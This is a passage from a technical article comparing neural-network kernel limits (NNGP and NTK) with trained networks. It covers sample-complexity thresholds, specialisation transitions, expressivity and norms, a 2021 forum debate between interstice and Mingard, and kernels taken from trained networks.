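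The approximation requires c_ℓ to fall quickly with ℓ and the data to look roughly Gaussian. It worked less well on MNIST and on a table of mushroom characteristics than on photographs. For kernels with a kink, such as those from ReLU networks, the variance must also be spread over enough directions. Karkada and colleagues measure this spread with the effective dimension (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i², which is about 9 for CIFAR-5m without whitening. Their rule of thumb for another kinked kernel is an effective dimension of at least 20, so they whitened the images in some tests.

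They also trained three-layer ReLU networks with feature learning on single polynomials, and the training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the predicted kernel eigenvalue. The kernel's eigenvalues therefore predict which functions a network learns first, even when the kernel does not describe the network's training.

### Random networks as targets

The theory above gives the kernel's error but not the lowest error that any method could reach. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, calculated this lowest error for a family of targets. Their inputs are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates, and the labels come from a network with random weights whose width grows in proportion to d. The learner knows this network's architecture but not its weights.

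When n is also proportional to d, there are too few examples to learn any of the target's nonlinear part, so it acts as noise, and the best possible error is the same as for a linear function with noisy labels. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, reaches the best possible squared error if the penalty equals the ratio of this effective noise to the linear signal. Kernel regression also reaches it with the right diagonal constant, so no trained network can do better than either method in this regime.

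A ReLU target with one hidden layer and unit variances, shifted so that each hidden unit averages zero, has an output variance of 0.341. The linear part accounts for 0.250 of this, and the other 0.091 acts as noise. Every method therefore has a squared error of at least 0.091, or 27% of the variance, however large the fixed ratio n/d is.

The best constant to add to a kernel's diagonal can be negative, and was about −0.24 in one of the paper's examples. The nonlinear part of a kernel already acts like a positive diagonal constant, and if that is larger than the target's effective noise, the added constant has to offset the excess. A search over only positive constants would make such a kernel look worse than it is.

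In simulations with d = 500 and a target network of 700 tanh units, ridge and kernel regression matched the theoretical limit, and a trained network of 1,500 units did no better. The theory rests on a conjecture that the outputs of networks sampled from the posterior are jointly normal. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) has since proved this conjecture for networks of any depth.

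### Counting terms for 30 inputs

The result changes when n grows like d². Cui and colleagues simulated this case with d = 30 and a target network of 20 hidden units. They trained a network of 30 hidden units with Adam for 2,000 passes through the data and compared it with an optimally regularised kernel. The network's squared error fell to around 10⁻⁵, about a thousandth of the kernel's.

The inputs are equally spread in all directions, so a rotation-invariant kernel gives nearly the same eigenvalue to all polynomial terms of the same degree and has to learn them at about the same time. The number of terms of degree ℓ in 30 variables is the binomial coefficient C(29 + ℓ, ℓ). The next table lists these counts with the mean square of each degree's part of a ReLU target's output, calculated from the Hermite expansion of the ReLU.

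| Degree | Number of terms | Terms up to this degree | Mean square in a ReLU target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 465 | 496 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 4,960 | 5,456 | 0 |
| 4 | 40,920 | 46,376 | 0.007 |
| 5 and above | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.005 |

With n around d² = 900, the kernel has enough learnability for the 496 terms up to degree two and little for anything else. The part it misses has a mean square of 0.011, about a thousand times 10⁻⁵, so the missing high-degree terms account for the whole gap in the simulation.

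The target network has 20 × 30 hidden weights and 20 output weights. These 620 numbers determine the coefficients of every polynomial term, so the coefficients are far from independent. A learner that searches over networks has only 620 unknowns to find, and 900 noise-free labels are in principle enough. The kernel cannot use the relations between coefficients, so it must learn each one from its own share of the data.

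Under the conservation law, even if a kernel could put all 900 units of learnability into the 40,920 degree-four terms, their average learnability would be 2.2%, and about 96% of the squared error in those terms would remain. To learn them properly, the kernel needs more than 40,000 examples. Unlike a ReLU target, an S-shaped target such as tanh has a cubic part and no quadratic part, so the next step after the linear part is to learn 4,960 cubic terms, still eight times the number of weights.

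The kernel can represent these terms, so its error here comes from having too few examples. The comparison is also as favourable to the network as it could be, because the target is itself a small network of the same type, the labels have no noise, and the trained network is slightly wider than the target.

### Where a network recovers the hidden weights

Counting parameters suggests that n of order d² is enough, but it doesn't give the exact number of examples a network needs. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, calculated the number for Bayesian networks with one hidden layer. As in the previous problem, another network of the same design generates the labels for Gaussian inputs, and its width is proportional to d.

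They found two phases. At small n/d², the Bayesian network learns only the target's linear part and, gradually, its quadratic part. Its hidden weights do not align with the target's, and its error is the same whether the target's weights are Gaussian or ±1. Above a threshold called the specialisation transition, individual hidden units start to match individual units of the target. The higher-degree terms, which had acted as noise, then become informative all at once, and the error drops.

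Whether this transition exists depends on the activation function and the distribution of hidden weights:

| Activation | Gaussian hidden weights | Hidden weights of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purely quadratic | No transition | Transition |
| With terms above degree two (ReLU, tanh) | Transition | Transition |

The exception comes from a symmetry. The sum x₁² + x₂² equals ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)², so two different pairs of hidden units give the same output. With quadratic units and equal output weights, any rotation of the hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so no amount of data can identify the true ones. Knowing that all weights are ±1 rules out almost all the rotations, as does any term above degree two in the activation.

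For a ReLU network of width d/2 with Gaussian weights, equal output weights and label noise of variance 0.1, the predicted transition is at n/d² ≈ 5.54. At d = 150, which Barbier and colleagues used in simulations, this is about 125,000 examples for 11,250 hidden weights, or 11 per weight. The noise probably explains much of why so many examples are needed. The terms above degree two have a mean square of 0.011, a ninth of the noise variance, whereas the 30-input experiment had no noise.

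The team's second paper, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), lets the output weights differ between hidden units. Units with the largest output weights affect the labels most, so the network recovers them first, and the single transition becomes a sequence of transitions. For tanh networks, which have no quadratic part to learn, the error stays flat until the first transition and then falls suddenly.

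These thresholds mark when the data contain enough information to determine the solution, but training may not find it at that point. For ReLU targets with equal output weights, Monte Carlo sampling from random starting weights stayed at the higher error even beyond the transition, while sampling that started at the target's own weights reached the lower error. Adam's error was also close to the higher level. When either method did find the better solution, the time required grew exponentially with d, which may be why Adam succeeded so easily with 30 inputs. The calculated transition is therefore only a lower bound on the n at which a trained network crosses over.

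Unequal output weights seem to make training easier. With Gaussian output weights, Adam reached an error below the first-phase error at large n/d², although Barbier and colleagues consider the evidence on training difficulty inconclusive. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies output weights that fall off as a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−β). Its theory covers activations without a quadratic part, such as tanh.

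A hidden unit with output weight v_i becomes recoverable when (n/d)v_i²/(noise variance + current error) exceeds a fixed threshold. The number of recoverable units therefore grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and the best possible error is proportional to that number times d/n. For β = 1, a hundred times as much data makes ten times as many units recoverable and divides the error by ten. Once all units are recoverable, a hundred times as much data divides the error by a hundred.

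Networks trained with Adam followed these rates closely when their width was near the number of recoverable units, but wider networks overfitted. In the main experiments, the target had 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, and so 20,000 hidden weights and 1.35 million cubic terms. A kernel would have to learn those cubic terms together, while the network can improve one hidden unit at a time.

All three papers use heuristic methods from statistical physics, and the first two describe their formulas as approximations. The predictions agree well with simulation, but much of the supporting Monte Carlo work started from the target's weights. For networks with several hidden layers, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) predicts that specialisation begins in the layers nearest the input and spreads to the deeper ones, and that training algorithms can again get stuck before reaching it.

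### Inputs with a few strong directions

So far the inputs have varied equally in all directions, which is the worst case for a kernel. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, let the inputs vary more along some directions than others. The target depends only on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along those d₀ directions as along the rest. For rotation-invariant kernels, the dimension that matters is then

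d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

and the paper proves that a kernel needs about d_eff^ℓ examples to learn the degree-ℓ part of the target. If n is well between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1), the kernel learns everything up to degree ℓ and essentially nothing above it.

The paper's simulations use d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. For three values of r² in the range they cover, the theorem gives these orders of magnitude:

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for degree two | Examples for degree three |
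|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as if it had been given the 16 directions that matter. A network can find those directions from the labels, so it depends much less on the variance ratio. Ghorbani and colleagues proved an upper bound, independent of r², on the error of the best network of a given width. In simulation, the trained network's test error was well below the NTK's at every ratio. It also rose as r² fell, though more slowly than the kernel's, and the paper does not explain this.

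The size of the gap thus depends on whether the directions that matter for the labels are also the ones along which the inputs vary most. In photographs they mostly are, since the broad patterns of light and dark that account for most of the variance also carry much of the information about the class. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST by adding noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, which spreads the variance over more directions. A two-layer network and its kernels had comparable accuracy on the original images, but the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network as noise was added.

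A second test did the reverse, replacing the coarse patterns in CIFAR-10 images with random noise of the same covariance so that only the fine detail was informative. The performance of the five-layer Myrtle network again dropped much less than that of its convolutional kernel.

### From model problems to photographs

The kernel half of the theory carries over well to real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, which gives 4.7 million polynomial terms up to degree two. If the images varied equally in all directions, the average learnability of these terms with 45,000 images would be below 1%, and a kernel could learn little beyond a linear function. Real images have a few dominant directions, and Karkada and colleagues show that this structure, together with the labels, is enough to reproduce a kernel's learning curve. Their method predicts squared error, not accuracy, and does not cover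 convolutional kernels, which are not rotation-invariant.

The thresholds calculated for networks in these model problems don't match the sample sizes at which real networks overtake their kernels. With d = 3,072, d² is about 9 million, yet networks with pooling start to outperform their kernels at 10,000 images or fewer. Replacing d with an effective dimension would lower the threshold, but nobody has shown that the specialisation theory still holds with that change. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that nonlinear models describe the low-dimensional structure of real images better than a set of fixed directions does.

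The result that kernels are optimal when n is proportional to d also has a limited scope. Cui and colleagues compare it loosely with the finding that networks barely beat kernels on small datasets, but it concerns labels from a random fully connected network, for which a few examples reveal only a linear trend. On photographs, a well-trained network with pooling can have an advantage over kernels at ten images because it has a built-in tolerance to shifts, and this does not contradict the theory.

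Measured error curves on image data are smooth, with no visible sharp transitions. The power-law model may explain why. When a target contains many features of steadily decreasing importance, each becomes learnable at a different n, and the separate drops in error merge into a smooth curve. Nguyen and Barbier motivate the power-law assumption by citing the power laws found in image spectra and word frequencies, but note that these do not measure the importance of features directly.

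## What low kernel accuracy shows about expressivity

On all of CIFAR-10, the ten-layer Myrtle kernel makes about 40% more mistakes than the trained network of the same design. This gap does not by itself show that the network can express functions that its infinite-width limit cannot, because "can express" can refer to four different claims, and a test score is direct evidence for only one of them.

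| Claim | What it would mean for the NNGP to fall short |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some functions stay out of reach however much data the model gets |
| Fitting | The model cannot reproduce some sets of training labels |
| Cost in examples | The model can reach the function, but only with many more labelled examples |
| Cost in parameters | A small trained network can hold the function, while a network with random hidden layers has to be very large |

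A model can be expressive enough to fit its training data and still generalise badly. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, recalls an experiment in which large networks reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 images with randomised labels, but learned nothing that would help them classify new images.

### Fitting any labels

If s² is zero, the NNGP reproduces its training labels exactly whenever the kernel matrix K(D, D) has an inverse. To see when it does, take any coefficients c₁, …, c_n and form the weighted sum of a random network's outputs at the n training inputs. With one hidden layer, the variance of that sum is

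cᵀK(D, D)c = σ_b² (Σ c_i)² + σ_w² E[(Σ c_i φ(h(x_i)))²]

The matrix has no inverse only if this variance is zero for some coefficients that are not all zero. The same weighted sum of responses would then have to be zero for every hidden unit, whatever its incoming weights.

This cannot happen with ReLU units that have random biases if the inputs are all different. As a unit's bias b increases with its incoming weights w held fixed, its response to x_i stays at zero until b reaches −w·x_i and then grows with slope 1, so the slope of the weighted sum changes by c_i at that value of b. For almost every w, these n values of b are all different. If the sum is zero for all b, its slope never changes, so every c_i must be zero.

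Deeper networks keep this property. If one layer's kernel matrix is invertible, the sums that reach the next layer's units can take any combination of values, so no fixed relation holds between the responses. Even with an invertible matrix, rounding error can make the solver fail, as it did for the CNN-GAP kernel in single precision.

### Approximating any function

A classical theorem shows that networks with one hidden layer, biases and a non-polynomial activation can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy. Functions built from the NNGP kernel of such networks can do the same. The argument is the one above, with a weighted average over the whole region in place of the sum over training inputs. Mathematicians call such a kernel universal, and it stays universal as layers are added.

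The guarantee depends on the activation, the biases and sometimes the depth.

| Fully connected network | What it cannot represent | What removes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden ReLU layer, no bias, inputs of length 1 | Odd functions other than linear ones | A bias or a second hidden layer |
| ReLU, no bias, any depth | Outputs that don't scale with the length of the input | A bias, or rescaling all inputs to one length |
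| tanh, no bias, any depth | Functions for which f(−x) differs from −f(x) | A bias |
| Polynomial activation, fixed depth | Polynomials above a certain degree | Another activation |

Six evenly spaced points on a circle, labeled alternately 1 and −1, are enough to show the limit in the first row. A ReLU unit without a bias responds to x and to −x with values that differ by exactly w·x, because one of the two responses is always zero. For any network built from such units, f(x) − f(−x) is therefore a linear function of x. The point at 60° is the vector sum of the points at 0° and 120°, so its difference must equal the sum of theirs. Fitting the labels requires differences of 2 at both 0° and 120°, which sum to 4, but a difference of −2 at 60°, so no such network can fit all six points.

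The kernel matrix for these six points therefore has an eigenvalue of zero. With σ_w² = 2, adding a bias with σ_b² = 1 raises that eigenvalue to 0.025, and adding a second hidden layer instead raises it to 0.063. Either change lets the NNGP fit the labels.

The second layer works because of the powers in the kernel. For inputs of length 1 with dot product u, the one-layer ReLU kernel is

1/π + u/2 + u²/(2π) + u⁴/(24π) + …

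and it has no odd power above the first. Putting this series into itself, as the next layer does, produces every power of u with a positive coefficient, which is enough for universality on the sphere.

These exceptions cannot explain why a trained network beats its own kernel, because finite networks of the same design have the same limits at any width. For example, no training method will make a one-layer ReLU network without biases fit the alternating labels. The exceptions are also rare in practice. The networks in the 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10 had biases, and even with a purely quadratic activation, the kernel for CIFAR-10 images would have about 4.7 million polynomial terms, more than enough to fit 50,000 labels.

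### The norm of a function

A universal kernel can reach every continuous function, but some take far more data than others. The measure of this is the function's norm. If a target is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, with weights v_i and eigenvalues λ_i, its squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σ v_i²/λ_i

The NNGP's posterior mean is the function with the smallest RKHS norm that fits the training labels exactly. With label noise of variance s², it instead minimises the squared training error plus s² times the squared norm. Universality guarantees only that the kernel's eigenvalues λ_i are all above zero. If the target lies along an eigenfunction with a tiny eigenvalue, its norm is very large, and many functions with smaller norms will fit a small training set equally well.

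On the six points, with the bias included, the function that fits the alternating labels has a squared norm of 244. If three neighbouring points are labelled 1 and the other three −1, the squared norm is 30. The kernel can fit both patterns, but given only some of the six labels, its predictions favour the smoother one. The difference can be much larger. In the earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.001, a target in the second group has a squared norm of 1,000, and after 500 examples the kernel had learned only about half of it.

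A function can even have an infinite norm and still be within reach. Consider the function computed by a single ReLU unit, φ(w₀·x), on inputs with at least two dimensions. The functions with finite norm under a one-layer NNGP kernel are averages over all possible hidden units,

f(x) = E[a(w) φ(w·x)]

and, up to a constant, the squared norm is the smallest possible value of E[a(w)²]. To pick out one unit, a(w) must be zero everywhere except in a spike at w₀. As the spike narrows, its height grows faster than its width shrinks, so the average of its square has no limit. The kernel can approximate the single unit by averaging over a small cone of directions around w₀, and the approximation improves as the cone narrows, but so does the norm grow.

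When the input has many dimensions, the cone contains very few units. With 30 inputs, only about one random direction in 230,000 lies within 45° of any given direction. A trained network can represent this function with one hidden unit and 31 weights, while a network with a frozen random hidden layer would need about 230,000 units to have, on average, one within 45° of the right direction. Both networks can represent the target, and they differ only in the number of parameters and examples they need.

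### The exchange between interstice and Mingard

These distinctions were central to a 2021 discussion on the linked forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In the post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, the pseudonymous contributor interstice argued that hidden units do not change in the NNGP and NTK limits, so a unit that detects cars would have to be there from the start, which is extremely unlikely. For this reason, interstice doubted that the match between SGD and Bayesian sampling reported by Mingard and colleagues would extend to complex tasks.

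interstice accepted that the NNGP and NTK can approximate arbitrary functions of inputs with a fixed number of dimensions, but argued that the right standard is data efficiency, meaning how many examples a method needs compared with other methods.

In a comment on the post, johnswentworth objected that the relevant features might be combinations of units, which could change even if no single unit does. interstice conceded that some combinations do change, including the network's output. But the tangent kernel stays fixed, and it determines what the model learns from further data.

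interstice also withdrew part of the original claim. The post says that these models cannot do transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related one from fewer examples. In the comments, interstice called this "a bit careless" and said that the NTK does the minimal amount possible. It carries over the old function as a starting point but uses the same kernel for the new task. Suppose a model has learned to output 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the new task reverses the labels. Away from the new training images, the fixed-kernel model keeps predicting the old, now wrong, labels. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs can reuse that distinction and flip the sign.

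Mingard replied in comments on LessWrong that learning features matters because it allows a network to be narrow, not because it improves the network's inductive bias, meaning its preference among functions that fit the training data. A very wide network can fit the training set with frozen random hidden layers, but a very thin one has to adapt them. His example was ResNet18 on ImageNet, where the inputs have about 200,000 dimensions and the layers are at least a hundred times narrower. He called the claim a conjecture, and said he would accept it only after a rigorous comparison between finite networks trained by SGD and the same networks sampled at random.

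Both sides thus agreed that the NNGP's low accuracy is not evidence that it can represent too few functions, but they disagreed about whether learned features reduce the number of examples a task needs.

### Testing the two claims

Mingard's main argument is about random sampling, in which one draws all the weights at random and keeps the network only if it fits the training labels. He pointed out that one gets the same distribution of functions by drawing and freezing the hidden layers, then sampling the last layer, and ignoring any hidden layers that do not allow a fit. He inferred that feature learning cannot affect inductive bias, at finite or infinite width.

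The equivalence is correct, but discarding hidden layers is itself a form of feature learning. Suppose a small network has only two possible hidden layers, A and B, which are equally likely. Random output weights fit the labels one time in 10,000 with A and one time in 100 with B. Sampling whole networks until one fits gives B 99% of the time. Drawing one hidden layer, keeping it, and sampling only output weights until they fit gives B half the time. The labels affect which hidden layer is chosen in the first procedure but not in the second. The two procedures agree only if every hidden layer fits the labels equally often, as happens when the width goes to infinity with n fixed. The labels' influence on the hidden layer is the flexibility that Aitchison found in finite Bayesian networks.

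The argument also assumes that SGD behaves like random sampling. Mingard supported this by saying that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges to the Boltzmann distribution, a posterior with an adjustable noise level. That holds when the steps include the right kind of random noise and training runs long enough, but plain gradient descent stops at a minimum. His experiments are better evidence, although they covered only easy tasks.

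If learning features only allowed networks to be narrower, its benefit would vanish for models with unlimited capacity. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss and Cunningham tested something close to this by replacing ordinary networks with deep Gaussian processes, in which each unit is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. These models have unlimited capacity even with one unit per layer, so extra width cannot add any. Pleiss and Cunningham proved that the models still turn into ordinary Gaussian processes as they widen, and that their posterior depends less and less on the data. Test performance was best at a width of one or two, so adapting the hidden layers still helped when capacity was not a constraint.

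Direct comparisons with kernels also count against the general claim. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London, Mingard and colleagues attribute the trained network's large lead over kernels on staircase functions to its ability to adapt its hidden representations to the data.

Feature learning also persists at infinite width under the maximal update scaling, as Microsoft Research notes. According to the Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, networks that learn features tend to perform better when they are wider. If feature learning only compensated for limited width, it should have become less useful as networks widened.

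interstice's position holds up better on the mechanism than on its consequence. The hidden layers do stay fixed in the NNGP and NTK limits, and no later work disputes this. But whether a model without feature learning describes real networks poorly depends on the task and architecture. Fully connected networks on photographs did no better than their kernels when neither used augmentation, and in the experiments of Geiger and colleagues feature learning usually made them worse. On those tasks, Mingard's claim that features do not improve inductive bias fits the evidence.

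interstice's main experimental evidence was a comparison between finite networks and their own starting kernels. The kernel was behind by 0.5 points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet, which suggests that the gap grows with the difficulty of the task. Finite starting kernels are a harsh test of the infinite limit, however. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, error fell more slowly with n for the finite starting kernel than for the infinite NTK, and interstice noted that the gap shrank in much wider networks.

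Mingard and colleagues had shown that functions with a high probability under random weights are simple. In the same exchange, interstice pointed out that this does not mean that every simple function is probable, which a true preference for simplicity would require. Mingard agreed, and gave the identity function as an example of a simple function with a low probability, which might explain why neural networks struggle to learn it. A function can therefore have a short description and still have a large norm under the NNGP kernel.

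### Kernels taken from trained networks

Unlike a trained network, the NNGP is a kernel method, and its kernel does not depend on the labels. If being a kernel method caused its lower accuracy, a kernel adapted to the labels would also be less accurate than a trained network. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of kernel with trained networks on 121 tabular datasets from the UCI repository. The adapted kernel was a trained network's after-kernel, used in ordinary kernel ridge regression on the same training data.

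They also trained a kernel directly, without ever using the network's output. Their objective estimates the kernel's error on new data from the training set alone:

KARE = [tᵀ(K + s²I)⁻²t / n] / [tr((K + s²I)⁻¹) / n]²

K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is the training error up to a factor of s⁴. The denominator corrects for how easily the kernel fits any labels, so a kernel whose training error is low only because it is flexible doesn't get a low score.

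| Method | Mean accuracy, 121 datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Kernel trained with KARE | 85.5 |
| After-kernel of a trained network | 85.1 |
| Laplace kernel (not derived from a network) | 83.8 |
| Fixed NTK | 82.7 |
| Trained network | 79.4 |

The after-kernel is almost 6 points ahead of the network. Some of this lead comes from how Schwab and colleagues selected their models. For their kernels, they report the highest held-out accuracy over a grid that includes 100 combinations of learning rate, depth and width, and on a small dataset the best of 100 scores can be several points too high. The networks were also small, with at most 512 units per layer, and trained networks are not at their best on tabular data. The table is better evidence that a kernel can keep up with a network than that it is superior. The after-kernels of Vyas and colleagues also kept up with their networks on images.

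Schwab and colleagues explain the match by looking at the end of training. Once a network's gradient kernel stops changing, further training amounts to kernel regression on the remaining errors. In principle, the final prediction is the network's output at that point plus a correction from the kernel. In their experiments, the kernel alone did better than this sum, so the network's output was unnecessary.

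The after-kernel's advantage cannot come from greater capacity. The gradient kernel of a network with P weights has rank at most P both before and after training, so training does not raise the limit on how many labels the kernel can fit. Training instead changes the kernel's similarities between inputs, so that functions related to the labels have smaller norms and take fewer examples to learn.

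### Depth in fully connected ReLU kernels

For fully connected ReLU networks, deeper kernels are not much better than shallow ones, even though depth is the usual explanation of a network's expressive power. When Liu and colleagues added a second hidden layer to both the kernels and the networks in their simulation, the NNGP's error barely changed, while the network's fell by about 7%.

The experiment cannot show much about depth, though. The targets came from a one-layer NTK, so a second layer was not needed to represent them. The two-layer network also trained for 6,000 passes through the data and the one-layer network for only 3,000, so longer training may account for its improvement.

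The mathematics gives a better reason to expect little from depth. For two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle θ, with σ_w² = 2 and no bias, the NNGP kernel with L hidden layers is approximately

1 − θ²/2 + Lθ³/(3π)

An extra layer changes the coefficient of the cubic term but not the other two. The cubic term gives the kernel a slight kink at θ = 0, which determines how quickly the eigenvalues fall for functions that vary on ever finer scales. The power of θ is the same at every depth, so the rate of decline is too. Bietti and Bach proved in 2021 that the eigenvalues of ReLU kernels on the sphere decline at the same rate for deep and shallow networks, with only the constants differing. Without a bias, the second hidden layer adds the odd functions missing from the one-hidden-layer kernel, but later layers add no new ones.

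This matches the results on images, where the best fully connected ReLU kernel for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images had only three layers. In a trained network, each layer can build on what earlier layers have learned, as with the staircase functions, so a small deep network can represent a function that would require many more units in a shallow one. A fixed kernel's intermediate layers are random, so later layers have nothing learned to build on.

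### What a low score does show

If the NNGP could not represent the functions a task requires, its error would stop falling however many training images were used. Adlam and colleagues ran kernels on millions of images and saw no such floor. The trained network's lead over a kernel is therefore best measured by how many more examples it takes for the kernel to match the network. On some tasks, such as the dogs and horses task of Vyas and colleagues, that lead grows with the size of the training set.

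Comparisons between kernels also show that accuracy is a poor measure of expressivity. The fully connected NNGP can approximate any continuous function of the image. An eight-layer CNN-VEC with 3 × 3 filters can represent only sums of functions of patches up to 17 pixels wide, with a separate function for each position. A CNN-GAP is even more restricted because it applies the same function at every position. Yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as the set of representable functions shrank, from 58.6% for the plain fully connected NNGP to 78.0% for the plain CNN-GAP NNGP. The restrictions rule out functions that are unlikely to describe photographs, leaving fewer functions for the training examples to distinguish.

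The CNN-VEC kernel's low accuracy comes partly from the loss of weight sharing at infinite width. The locally connected network with the same kernel can represent every function the convolutional network can, but the preference for using the same feature detector across the image is lost, so the kernel needs more examples to compensate.
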